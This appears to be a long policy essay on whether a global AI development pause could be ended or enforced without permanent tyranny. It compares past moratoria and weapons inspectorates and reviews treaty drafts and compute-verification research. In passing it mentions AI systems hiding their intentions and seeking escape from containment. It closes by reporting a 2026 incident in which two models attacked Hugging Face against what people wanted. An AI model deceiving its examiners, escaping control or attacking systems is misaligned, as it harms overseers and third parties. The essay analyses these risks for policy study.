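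The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left underground tests legal, largely because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections they needed to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The Geneva talks helped prepare the treaty, so the moratorium had some value. But the moratorium belongs in neither of Barnett's groups, because it collapsed, as Amodei fears an AI pause would, and was neither lifted by agreement nor continued by law.

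### Why some pauses ended and others lasted

| Moratorium | Who could end it | What was enough to end it | Who gained from resuming | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | The scientists who were observing it | Safeguards that they thought adequate | Most molecular biologists, and later drug companies | Delayed discoveries and medicines |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | The White House and the health department | A new procedure for reviewing projects | A small number of laboratories | Disputed, since scientists disagree about how useful the work is |
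| Commercial whaling, 1982 | Three-quarters of the members voting | Never defined | Small industries in a few countries | Low for most members |
| German reactors, 2011 | The government, then parliament | A political judgement after a safety review | The power companies and their customers | High, but spread over many people |

The recombinant DNA pause ended fastest because the people who decided to end it were the ones who most wanted to get back to work. Their role also caused some distrust. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought NIH had a conflict of interest in regulating research it paid for, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, set up its own committee to check laboratories at its universities. If AI companies could decide when an AI pause ended, many people would doubt that it was safe to end it, even if few expected it to last too long.

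Both pauses on biology research ended without anyone having to prove that the research was safe. The scientists at Asilomar asked whether they could contain a mistake, and officials in 2017 asked whether they had a way to review each project. Barnett expects an AI pause to be extended by default because regulators might demand proof that a new system is safe. He doubts anyone could supply that proof for decades, since a system might hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely. The biology cases support his worry about that standard, but they also suggest that governments can choose a different one. Whether containment would be good enough for AI is much less clear, because an AI system, unlike a weakened bacterium, might look for a way out.

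Public opposition seems to explain these outcomes better than money does. The German power companies had far more money than the virologists, but they lost their reactors, while the virologists got their funding back in 2017. Nuclear power had for 30 years faced a mass movement and a political party committed to ending it, whereas few voters in 2017 had heard of gain-of-function research. Once the pandemic made that research famous, the restrictions came back. AI companies are richer than either group, but AI is also much better known than virology was in 2017, so their wealth might not protect them from lasting restrictions if AI is unpopular.

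Four cases are too few to separate these causes. Officials or scientists lifted the two pauses on research, while the two pauses on established industries with organised opponents lasted. An AI pause would cover research inside a large industry, so neither pair is a close match.

Resuming AI development could also be more dangerous than resuming was in most of these cases. Barnett points out that if chips kept improving during a pause, companies could suddenly train much stronger systems when it ended, and that governments might anticipate this and keep extending the pause. Nothing similar happened with whales or reactors. The nearest parallel is the autumn of 1961, when the Soviet Union tested within weeks nuclear weapons it had been designing for years. A pause that also limited chip production, or that ended in steps, would make the sudden jump in capability smaller.

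## Weapons inspections in Europe, Iraq and Iran, and how they ended

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 had no inspectors, and after it collapsed Kennedy did not want another without them. Rival governments would also have little trust in each other's word about an AI pause, so a worldwide pause would probably need inspectors. But inspections require staff, a budget and access to secret sites, and proponents of the permanence argument could expect these to outlast the pause.

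American and Soviet missile inspections stopped on the day their treaty had set, but the UN took 16 years to close its inspectorate for Iraq. Governments still disagree about whether UN sanctions on Iran ended for good in 2025 or came back.

### Thirteen years of missile inspections

In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001).

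Inspectors from each side first checked the numbers at the roughly 160 declared sites, then watched crews crush, burn or blow up the missiles. They could also make short-notice visits to declared bases, including closed ones. The treaty, reproduced in NTI's *INF Treaty Text* (1987), allowed each side 20 such visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five, or 185 in all.

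Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* describes how these visits worked. The visiting side gave at least 16 hours' notice of an inspection but did not say which site it wanted to see. A team of up to ten inspectors landed at an agreed airport and named the site between four and 24 hours later. The host then had one hour to stop any missiles from leaving the site and nine hours to get the inspectors there. The inspectors could spend a day looking into any building or vehicle large enough to hide a banned missile, though only their hosts could operate the cameras. They reported what they had seen, and their governments decided whether the other side had broken the treaty.

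Each country could also keep up to 30 inspectors year-round at one of the other's missile factories. The Americans watched a plant at Votkinsk in Russia, which still made a legal long-range missile with a stage that looked much like one from a banned missile. They could weigh and measure large shipments as they left. The Soviets watched a plant at Magna, Utah. After the first two years, this factory monitoring would stop if neither country assembled such lookalike missiles for 12 months, and restart if either resumed.

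Over the 13 years of INF Treaty inspections, the United States carried out 540 and the other side 311, according to the American envoy Steven Steiner in International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). The State Department's fact sheet gives 851 American inspections and 540 by the other side, but 851 is the sum of Steiner's two figures, so the fact sheet probably gives the combined total as the American count by mistake.

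The right to inspect expired automatically on 31 May 2001, and the Russian inspectors left Magna. The Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001) reports that an American team stayed at Votkinsk because START, a treaty on long-range weapons, also allowed monitoring there. The Americans left in December 2009, when START expired.

The United States had created an On-Site Inspection Agency for the treaty, with an annual budget of $120 million and up to 200 inspectors and linguists. The agency took on work under other treaties, and in October 1998 the Pentagon abolished it and moved its functions into the new Defense Threat Reduction Agency, according to the Department of Defense's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (1998). On-site inspection became one of the new agency's eight directorates, the Arms Control Association reports. The institution survived,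 since the Pentagon still has inspectors, but the power that would worry a critic expired, because those inspectors can enter a Russian base only while a treaty gives them the right.

The ban on the missiles had no end date and outlasted the inspections by 18 years. In October 2018 President Trump said the United States would leave the treaty because Russia was violating it, which Russia denied. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave formal notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). By then neither country had inspection rights that might have helped settle the dispute. Those rights might not have helped much, because the short-notice visits covered only declared sites and Russia could have built and tested a new missile elsewhere. But an AI pause that outlasted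 its inspections would leave governments relying on spies and satellites, and a training run is much harder to see from space than a missile test.

### Iraq and the reverse veto

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in resolution 687 of April 1991. Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and any missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The Council created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy these weapons, and gave the nuclear work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The trade sanctions that the Council had imposed when Iraq invaded Kuwait stayed in force.

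The ban on Iraqi exports, chiefly oil, was to end once the UN Security Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. Meeting this exit condition required a new Council decision, with at least nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. A veto usually stops the Council from imposing something, but because these sanctions had no end date, a veto could keep them in force even if the other 14 members wanted to lift them. The legal scholar David Caron called this the "reverse veto" in 1993.

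Everyone knew the United States would veto lifting the sanctions on Iraq, so it never had to. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the Secretary of State, said her government disagreed with countries that wanted to lift the sanctions once Iraq had complied on weapons. American officials had made it fairly clear that they wanted Saddam Hussein gone first. This gave him less reason to cooperate, since he could have satisfied every inspector and still been under sanctions. An AI pause that needed every great power's consent to end would create the same problem if one of them gained from holding back its rivals.

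Caron suggested that the Council could write an easier voting rule for termination into the original resolution. A time limit goes further, because permanent members can veto a measure's renewal but can't use the veto to keep it in force. The arms embargo that the Council imposed on Ethiopia and Eritrea in May 2000 had a 12-month limit, so any permanent member could have ended it by blocking renewal. It lapsed on schedule in 2001.

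Despite Iraqi obstruction, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles and about 690 tonnes of chemical weapons agents, and in 1996 it demolished Iraq's main biological weapons plant. But it could not establish that nothing was left, partly because Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 and had poor records of doing so. In December 1998 the inspectors withdrew just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq refused to let them back. American newspapers soon reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government, which badly damaged the commission's standing.

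In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with a Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, UNMOVIC. In the same resolution, it offered to suspend most of the trade sanctions for 120 days at a time if Iraq cooperated. Each renewal would have needed a vote, so any permanent member could have brought the sanctions back by vetoing it. Iraq rejected the offer and admitted no inspectors until November 2002, when it was under threat of an American invasion. In early March 2003 UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, told the Council that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, not years. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

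Because Saddam Hussein's government had fallen, the United States wanted the sanctions lifted, and the Council ended most of them that May. An American-led search team found no stockpiles and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The reverse veto had kept the sanctions in place for years after most of the weapons they were meant to eliminate were gone.

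UNMOVIC remained in place for another four years, although its inspectors could not visit Iraq after the invasion, as the Arms Control Association's *Security Council Ends UNMOVIC* reports. Closing it required a vote, and the permanent members disagreed about how to do it. Russia wanted a definitive finding on Iraq's weapons, and its ambassador complained that the Council still had none, according to UN News' *Iraq*. Russia had also asked for parts of the American search team's findings but had not received them, according to an American diplomatic cable, Scoop's *Security Council Votes to Terminate Unmovic*. The Council ended the mandate on 29 June 2007 by 14 votes to none, with Russia abstaining rather than using its veto, as the United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors' Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007) records. The office formally closed on 29 February 2008,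 according to Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 10* (2008). The Council lifted the remaining UN limits on Iraq's weapons programmes in December 2010.

UNMOVIC arguably outlived its task, because closing it took agreement and few governments cared enough to seek it. But by then its inspectors could not enter Iraq, so it was more a nuisance than a tyranny, and its staff could not prevent the Security Council from closing it.

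### Iran's expiry dates and the snapback

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The Security Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231. The negotiators let the restrictions expire in stages rather than all on one date.

| Planned end | What would expire |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | UN arms embargo |
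| October 2023 | UN restrictions on missile technology |
| October 2025 | Resolution 2231 and what remained of its restrictions |
| January 2026 | Main limits on the number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium |
| January 2031 | Limits on how far Iran could enrich uranium and how much it could keep |
| January 2036 | Special monitoring of centrifuge parts |
| January 2041 | Special monitoring of uranium mines and mills |

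Iran's promise never to build nuclear weapons had no end date, and neither did its ordinary inspections by the IAEA.

Some of these restrictions expired on schedule despite pressure to extend them. In August 2020 the United States, which had left the deal two years earlier, proposed extending the arms embargo. Only the Dominican Republic voted with it, and the embargo expired that October. The UN missile restrictions also ended on time in 2023, although the European Union and Britain kept similar measures under their own laws. Countries that wanted an AI pause to continue could likewise prolong it at home under their own laws.

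The negotiators also had to plan for the possibility that Iran would cheat. If the Council had simply lifted its sanctions, Russia or China could have vetoed any attempt to restore them. To prevent this, the negotiators included a "snapback", which any party to the deal could trigger by notifying the Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief, which required at least nine votes and no veto (RFE/RL, 2025). If it failed to do so, the old sanctions returned automatically (UN News, 2025). The United States, Britain or France could therefore bring back the sanctions alone, by giving notice and then vetoing the resolution.

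The snapback and the reverse veto both let a single permanent member keep sanctions on a country, but the snapback had a time limit. It would expire with resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025 if nobody had used it by then.

The United States tried to restore UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020 by using the snapback provision in Security Council Resolution 2231. It argued that it could still do this after leaving the nuclear deal because the resolution named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed. The United States announced the next month that the sanctions were back, but almost everyone ignored the announcement.

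Britain, France and Germany, known as the E3, had stayed in the deal. By 2025 Iran had been exceeding its nuclear limits for six years, and in June that year Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites. The E3 triggered the snapback on 28 August, less than two months before their right to do so would have expired. Iran agreed with the IAEA on restoring inspections, but Security Council Report (2025) notes that the agreement set Iran no deadlines and that nobody could have verified its implementation within the 30 days.

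On 19 September, a resolution to continue Iran's sanctions relief failed, with four votes in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia) and nine against. A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the October deadline to 18 April 2026 to give talks more time. That draft also failed by four votes to nine, with Guyana and South Korea abstaining, according to the United Nations.

According to the E3, the UN sanctions returned on 28 September 2025. Russia, China and Iran say that the E3's notice was void, so the sanctions did not return and ended permanently when resolution 2231 expired on 18 October. Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026) sets out both positions. Russia mainly argues that the E3 skipped the deal's dispute-settlement procedure and broke the deal themselves by imposing sanctions on Iran. The E3 reply that they began that procedure in January 2020 and that Iran's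 violations were serious.

The E3 have a much stronger case than the United States had in 2020, because they were still parties to the deal and the resolution required only a notice and 30 days without a contrary vote. But the resolution did not say who should decide whether a notice was valid, so the Council argued over whether anyone had triggered a rule that was designed to work without agreement.

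The disagreement continued through the Council's meetings in 2026. At one meeting, Britain said that six earlier resolutions were back in force, according to the United Nations. Russia and China have objected even to holding meetings on the subject, and Russia demanded a vote on whether one session should take place, according to United Nations coverage. A United Nations transcript shows that China was still asking other members to treat the sanctions as over in the summer of 2026. The United States and Israel had begun new strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, according to Just Security's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026).

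In practice, each government follows the version of the law it prefers. An AI pause with a snapback could end in the same confusion, with some countries resuming development and others insisting that the pause was back in force. Its drafters could reduce the risk by naming a court or panel to rule on any snapback notice within days. An approaching expiry date also pressures whoever holds the snapback to use it before it lapses, which could make the last months of a pause the most dangerous.

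### Permanent inspectorates

The IAEA, founded in 1957, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), founded in 1997, were meant to be permanent. They are counterexamples to the idea that inspections usually end, but nobody broke a promise by keeping them going. The IAEA checks that governments do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons, a job that lasts as long as countries use nuclear material. Most of these inspections are carried out under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which its members made permanent in 1995.

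The OPCW is the more instructive case, because half of its work ended. Governments declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and its inspectors monitored their destruction until the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile in July 2023. The organisation stayed open because it also inspects ordinary chemical plants. These need continued checks, since a plant that makes pesticides could perhaps make a weapon. In 2018, after chemical attacks in Syria, its members had also expanded its powers, voting 82 to 24 over Russia's objections to let it name those responsible.

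This somewhat supports the permanence argument, because a permanent body gained a task that its founders had not given it, against the wishes of a great power. But it still cannot punish anyone. Both organisations report what they find and leave the response to governments, so neither is a world authority.

An AI pause would resemble the chemical case more than the missile case. A banned missile has no civilian use, and inspections can end once it is destroyed. Data centres, like chemical plants, would keep running for permitted purposes, so inspections would have to continue for as long as the restriction lasted.

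### How often international organisations die

Governments created 561 intergovernmental organisations between 1815 and 2005, and 218 of them, or 39 percent, had ceased to exist by 2015, although scholars of international relations have long assumed that such organisations rarely end. Those that ended lasted 23 years on average, and about half lasted no more than 20.

However, many of these endings were reorganisations. Successors replaced 61 of the organisations, as the United Nations replaced the League of Nations, and 40 more merged with or were absorbed by another body. Counting both groups as survivors lowers the share that ended from 39 percent to about 20 percent. Of the rest, members dissolved 58, and 48 ceased to exist after years of inactivity. Only four ended because their founding treaty expired, but this low figure is weak evidence about whether end dates work, since most founders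 never set one.

Global organisations were much less likely to die than regional ones, and European organisations were about seven times as likely to die as global ones. Organisations with a narrow purpose died more often than those with a broad one. Security organisations had the highest death rate, at least when organisations with successors are counted as survivors. A world authority over AI would probably have global membership, which is associated with survival, but also a narrow security task, which is associated with a higher death rate.

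Many international organisations ended during crises. In the 1940s, 29 percent of those in existence ended, compared with about 5 percent in the 1980s. *What Kills International Organizations?* also identifies external shocks as a leading cause. The prospect of an AI authority ending in another world war offers little reassurance that it would be temporary.

These counts leave out most of the inspectorates described above because they include only organisations with at least three member states and a permanent headquarters, and exclude bodies created by other organisations. The Security Council created UNSCOM and UNMOVIC, and the INF inspectors worked for their own governments. These inspectorates all ended or lost their original task, so the counts may make temporary inspectorates look more durable than they are.

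An organisation can also survive without doing much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classed about 52 percent of 70 international economic organisations as alive, 38 percent as "zombies" and 10 percent as dead. She counted an organisation as alive if it met regularly and made progress towards its goals, as a zombie if it kept meeting but made little or no progress, and as dead if it had no visible activity. She measured progress by whether members traded with one another at least as much as a standard economic model predicts from their size, distance and similar factors.

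Her figure of 10 percent is much lower than the 39 percent in the larger count, largely because the two measure different things. She tracked the condition of economic organisations from year to year since 1948, while the larger count measures the share of organisations of every kind that had died by 2015. Her test is also strict in one respect, since a group whose members trade little may still do useful work in other areas. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, achieved little on trade, but in 1990 it turned to security and sent forces into Liberia's civil war.

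Gray thinks organisations stay alive when they can attract good staff and act without constant interference from their members. This makes a temporary AI inspectorate hard to design, because talented and independent inspectors would be better at catching cheats but probably also better at finding new work for the inspectorate after the pause. A weak inspectorate might become a zombie during the pause, which would be worse if governments kept trusting its reports.

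### What makes an inspectorate easier to close

A fixed end date helped most in ending inspections. The INF inspections ended without a vote or a quarrel because the two governments had agreed on the date 13 years earlier, before either knew who would benefit. UNMOVIC had no end date, and closing it took a resolution even after it had lost all access to Iraq. But choosing a date well requires a good forecast. The INF negotiators expected the missiles to be gone within three years and allowed ten more years to check for new ones. Nobody can forecast as confidently how long it will take to learn to control advanced AI.

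Inspections are also easier to end when the inspectors have something to count. The INF inspectors could check a list of missiles against the wreckage. UNSCOM's task seemed similar, but because Iraq's records were missing, its inspectors had to search for weapons that might not exist, and such a search has no natural end. The inspectors of an AI pause could count large data centres, and perhaps the chips in them. Proving that there were no secret sites would be more like the search in Iraq.

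Whether inspectors are lent by governments or hired directly probably matters less. The American INF inspectors belonged to the Pentagon, which could give them other work, so few of their careers depended on that one treaty. UNSCOM also relied on staff lent by governments. UNMOVIC hired its own staff to be more independent, but the Security Council still closed it. The OPCW limits most of its staff to seven years, which prevents them from staying indefinitely but has not made the organisation temporary. Governments can easily recall inspectors they have lent, but they can also use them as spies. This did little harm under the INF Treaty, because each side knew that the inspectors visiting it worked for the other. UNSCOM's inspectors were supposed to work for the United Nations, and reports of eavesdropping gave Iraq an excuse to keep them out.

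## Whether an AI pause needs a world authority

Some critics of an AI pause think that inspections like those in Europe, Iraq and Iran would not be enough if the pause had to last for decades, and that only a world government could keep it going.

### Why a long pause might take a police state

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett argues that a country that broke a pause might within a decade become richer than the rest of the world combined, because he expects advanced AI to do much of the work that people do now. He compares enforcing a pause to stopping tax havens. Governments would collect more if they all taxed capital at a high minimum rate, but some countries keep undercutting the others because they profit from it. If governments can't stop that, Barnett argues, they are unlikely to stop a country from breaking a pause when it could gain much more. A world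 government might be able to, but creating one could mean war with countries that refused to join.

Barnett also reasoned, from an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, that developers should eventually be able to train a human-level AI with about 10^24 operations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. Even if an international ban made chips about ten times as expensive, he thought technical progress might cancel the increase within a decade. Better algorithms reduce the cost further, and small teams can find them and post them online. To stop that, governments would have to police "what is ordinarily considered free speech". Barnett concluded that a pause would probably need a global police state to last more than a few decades, though he called this uncertain.

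Nora Belrose, drawing on Barnett, argued that countries would probably never agree to a global pause, and that if they did, enforcing it would make permanent tyranny more likely. In June 2026 IGP, a group that studies internet governance, similarly argued that nobody could enforce a pause on large states that refused to comply, and that an effective pause would involve surveillance and control of computing worldwide.

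Barnett quoted a passage by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to show what a police state might look like. Bostrom (2019) imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones. Software would analyse the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer could question the wearer or send the police. The system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of the world's income.

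Bostrom was describing what it might take to survive if anybody could destroy a city using ordinary materials. For dangers that only states could create, he instead proposed a global institution strong enough to ban the technology and inspect for it. Training an advanced AI system is much closer to the second case as long as it takes thousands of specialised chips, but it would become the first if people could do it at home.

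The comparison with tax havens also understates how hard and risky it would be to break an AI pause. A tax haven needs little more than a law and some banks, and it costs its neighbours money. A country that broke the pause would need chips that only a few companies can make, and its neighbours might see it as a threat to their survival. It would also benefit only if it could control the AI it built. A government would therefore have little reason to cheat unless it thought the fears behind the pause were exaggerated, in which case it would have a very strong one.

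### How fast training could become cheap

Barnett's price for 10^24 operations has not changed much. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, could perform that many in two years. Those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, not counting electricity. But developers can now do much more with 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, developers can do as much with 10^24 operations in late 2026 as they could with about 27 times that many three years earlier.

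A simple calculation shows how long it would take before many more organisations could afford to break a pause. Suppose that a training run costs $1 billion when the pause begins, that algorithms improve by a factor *a* each year, and that the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, which means it falls by a factor of 1.32 a year. The cost of the same capability then falls by a factor of 1.32 × *a* each year. It reaches $1 million, a thousandth of the original cost, after *t* years, where

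*t* = ln(1,000) ÷ ln(1.32 × *a*).

| Algorithmic progress during the pause | Years until the run costs $1 million |
|---|---|
| Sixfold a year | 3.3 |
| Threefold a year | 5.0 |
| 20 percent a year | 15 |
| None | 25 |

If chips stopped improving too, the cost would stay at $1 billion.

With sixfold progress, the run would still cost about $126 million after one year, so governments could concentrate on big companies and on each other. After ten years, the formula gives a cost of about one dollar. That figure is not credible, but it shows why a decade-long pause would have to restrict research too.

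Even the shorter times in the table may be too pessimistic, because some of the most important improvements in algorithms show their full value only in large training runs, which a pause would forbid. A secret project might also be unable to get the chips, even at a low price. How intrusive a pause has to be depends heavily on how long it lasts and whether it restricts research. Barnett's argument applies to a pause of several decades but has little bearing on one of a year or two.

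### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. They propose a coalition of states led by the United States and China. Members could keep using existing AI models but could not train much stronger ones.

| Part | What it requires | Who decides |
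|---|---|---|
| Training | No training runs above 10^24 operations, and advance approval for runs above 10^22 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve each run between the two limits |
| Chips | Members declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s within 120 days and put it under monitoring. Inspectors track new chips from the factory | A technical body runs the monitoring, and the United States and China can jointly limit production |
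| Research | No work on much better general-purpose training methods, more efficient AI chips or ways to train outside monitored sites | The technical body defines the forbidden research, and each country enforces the ban at home |
| Surprise inspections | Access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country | The United States and China must both agree |
| Enforcement | Sanctions first, then sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes as a last resort | Any member may act |

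The upper training limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill, and developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set it low partly because they expect algorithms to improve before any agreement takes effect.

An executive council governs the coalition. Its first members are the United States and China, and it acts only by consensus. The council appoints the head of the technical body for a four-year term, renewable once, and can dismiss that person at any time. If waiting would be dangerous, the head can change the limits on training, clusters or research immediately, but the change ends automatically after 30 days unless the council approves it.

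Enforcement starts with a complaint. The accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. The council can then order closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. If these fail, or if there is no time for them, a member may take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include hacking and bombing data centres. The attacking country must publish its reasons and say what would make it stop. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the attack afterwards.

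These actions may be taken against any country, even one that has not joined. The draft also presumes that anyone who breaks its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. So a company that trained a somewhat oversized model for business reasons could expose its country to attack, although the attacker would have to show that force was necessary and proportionate.

### Two great powers in place of a world authority

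Under this draft, no body has authority over the United States and China. The technical body has no troops, and either government can veto what it does. If one government cheats, the other can impose sanctions, resume its own AI development or threaten force, much as it could under an arms control treaty. Scher and colleagues have therefore designed a pause without a world authority, at least for the two strongest countries.

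Other countries would have much less freedom, and to them the arrangement might look very much like a world authority led by the United States and China. A French laboratory that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present. The council can amend the agreement without a vote of the other members. A country that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and could still be attacked if it tried to develop superintelligence.

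The paper defends its proposed voting rules on the grounds that no agreement would work without the United States and China, and that the rules should reflect this. It adds that the two cannot simply ignore everybody else. It estimates that a pause covering only the United States and China would last a couple of years before another country caught up with where they had stopped. A pause of a year or so might therefore need only those two governments, while a longer one would require them to control what other countries did.

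The vetoes also weaken the agreement where it most needs to be strong. If American spies suspected a secret data centre in China, China could block the surprise inspection. The United States would then have to rely on its own intelligence and the threat of retaliation. That threat would be much less believable against China than against a small country, because bombing the site would risk nuclear war. The council also needs consensus to find an attack unjustified, so an attacker with a seat could presumably block that finding.

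State enforcement is therefore partly great-power control under another name. But a pause enforced this way might end differently from one enforced by a world authority with its own army. The draft's technical body depends on two rivals that pay for it and lend it inspectors, so it could hardly continue if one of them left. Smaller countries face the danger that the rivals cooperate too well. Both might enjoy deciding who may build advanced AI, and either could block a loosening of the rules, as the United States could with the sanctions on Iraq.

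### What inspectors could check now

Human inspectors can already do much of the work of verifying a pause. In a survey of methods, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded that inspectors could immediately begin to visit data centres, count chips and install cameras, but that most of the more technical methods needed years of research first. One promising method that needs only small changes to existing equipment is to slow the connections between groups of chips. This would hinder training more than everyday use, because chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions can manage with much less.

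*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware methods and finds that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed. For example, governments would like chips with a tamper-resistant meter that counts their operations. One estimate in the review is that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. Software can already recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95 percent accuracy in one set of tests. But those tests involved cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested whether an operator could disguise a training run. Electricity use alone can reveal a large cluster but can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as a climate simulation.

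Researchers are also looking for less intrusive methods. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world instead of installing a device on every chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests inspecting chips by video and randomly requiring buyers to send one back at short notice. Governments could try these methods under existing export controls, without waiting for a treaty. The methods would only detect violations, so governments would still have to decide how to respond.

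The hardest part of verification is finding undeclared chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into watching declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first two to remain workable even if dangerous training comes to need far fewer chips. If inspectors can't tell what a declared site is doing, they can cut its power. New chips are fairly easy to track because one company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and one other, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

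Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss chips hidden in smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has identified the sites of only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. If 1 percent of all the chips were held secretly, they could fill 20 sites of 10,000 chips each.

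Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used only public sources, so governments with spies, sales records and search warrants should do considerably better. Hidden chips would also wear out or become obsolete after some years, and tracking new chips would make them hard to replace. But Scher and colleagues, who propose a limit of 16 chips, acknowledge that clusters of 1,000 might be difficult to find and clusters of fewer than 100 might be very difficult.

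### Inspecting machines and watching people

Inspections of a few hundred large data centres would resemble what democracies already do. The United States keeps resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. Both monitor machines and materials at known sites and have little to do with how ordinary people live. A short pause that relied on such inspections would involve a different kind of surveillance from Bostrom's freedom tags.

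The ban on research is harder to defend in this way. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed around half of the new methods behind two well-known AI models using the computing power of fewer than eight H100s. The 2025 draft leaves clusters of up to 16 unmonitored. Much of the forbidden research could therefore take place on chips that no inspector sees, so governments would have to watch the researchers instead.

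Scher lists 28 ways to police such a ban. Some could start quickly and would threaten few people's freedom, such as paying and protecting whistleblowers. Others are much more intrusive:

- Inspectors could oversee software that monitors researchers' work computers.
- Researchers might have to work in secure rooms without their own phones.
- Governments could run sting operations to find people willing to join a secret project.
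- Investigators might use lie detectors, even though scientists have not established that these are reliable for screening.

Scher expects a ban to reduce total effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this estimate speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, then at 10 percent effort, a sixfold yearly improvement would fall to about 20 percent a year. At that rate, the million-dollar training run in the table above would arrive after about 15 years instead of about 3.

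The drawback is that governments would monitor thousands or tens of thousands of people because of what they know. That is a tiny share of humanity, and governments already closely monitor people who work with nuclear secrets. But AI research has been much more open than weapons research, and its boundaries are vague, so a government could easily call a critic's project forbidden research. Scher warns that officials could misuse some of these methods for political repression. The draft lets each researcher's home country oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, which helps protect researchers from foreign inspectors but not from their own government.

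AI systems may soon do most of this research themselves. Governments could then monitor AI systems more than people, which would raise fewer legal objections. But automation would also make cheating easier, because a secret project would no longer need to recruit rare experts who might reveal it. It would need only some hidden chips and a copy of a capable model.

A long pause therefore leads to intrusive surveillance whether or not governments restrict AI research. If they leave research free, training an AI takes less and less computing power, until they have to monitor ordinary computers. If they restrict it, they have to monitor researchers from the start. Scher and colleagues choose to restrict research because they doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. A pause of a year or two could largely avoid both kinds of surveillance.

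The draft could also become more intrusive over time. If dangerous training needed fewer chips, the technical body could lower the limit from 16 H100s to eight, and perhaps later to one, provided neither council member objected. Negotiators could prevent this by setting a minimum that only a new treaty could change, but the pause would stop working once dangerous training needed fewer chips than that. They would have to decide beforehand whether to accept that risk or allow the pause to extend into people's homes.

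### Comparing tyranny with catastrophe

Barnett agreed in 2023 that a clearly imminent AI catastrophe would be worse than a global police state. But he wanted strong evidence before anyone promoted such a state, and he thought the arguments for expecting a catastrophe were too abstract. He pointed out that GPT-4, then the leading model, seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult.

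The evidence became more concrete with the 2026 security breach at OpenAI, in which two models attacked Hugging Face. The breach showed that a model can understand what people want and still act against it, which makes Barnett's point about GPT-4 much less reassuring than it was. It did not show that a catastrophe is imminent.

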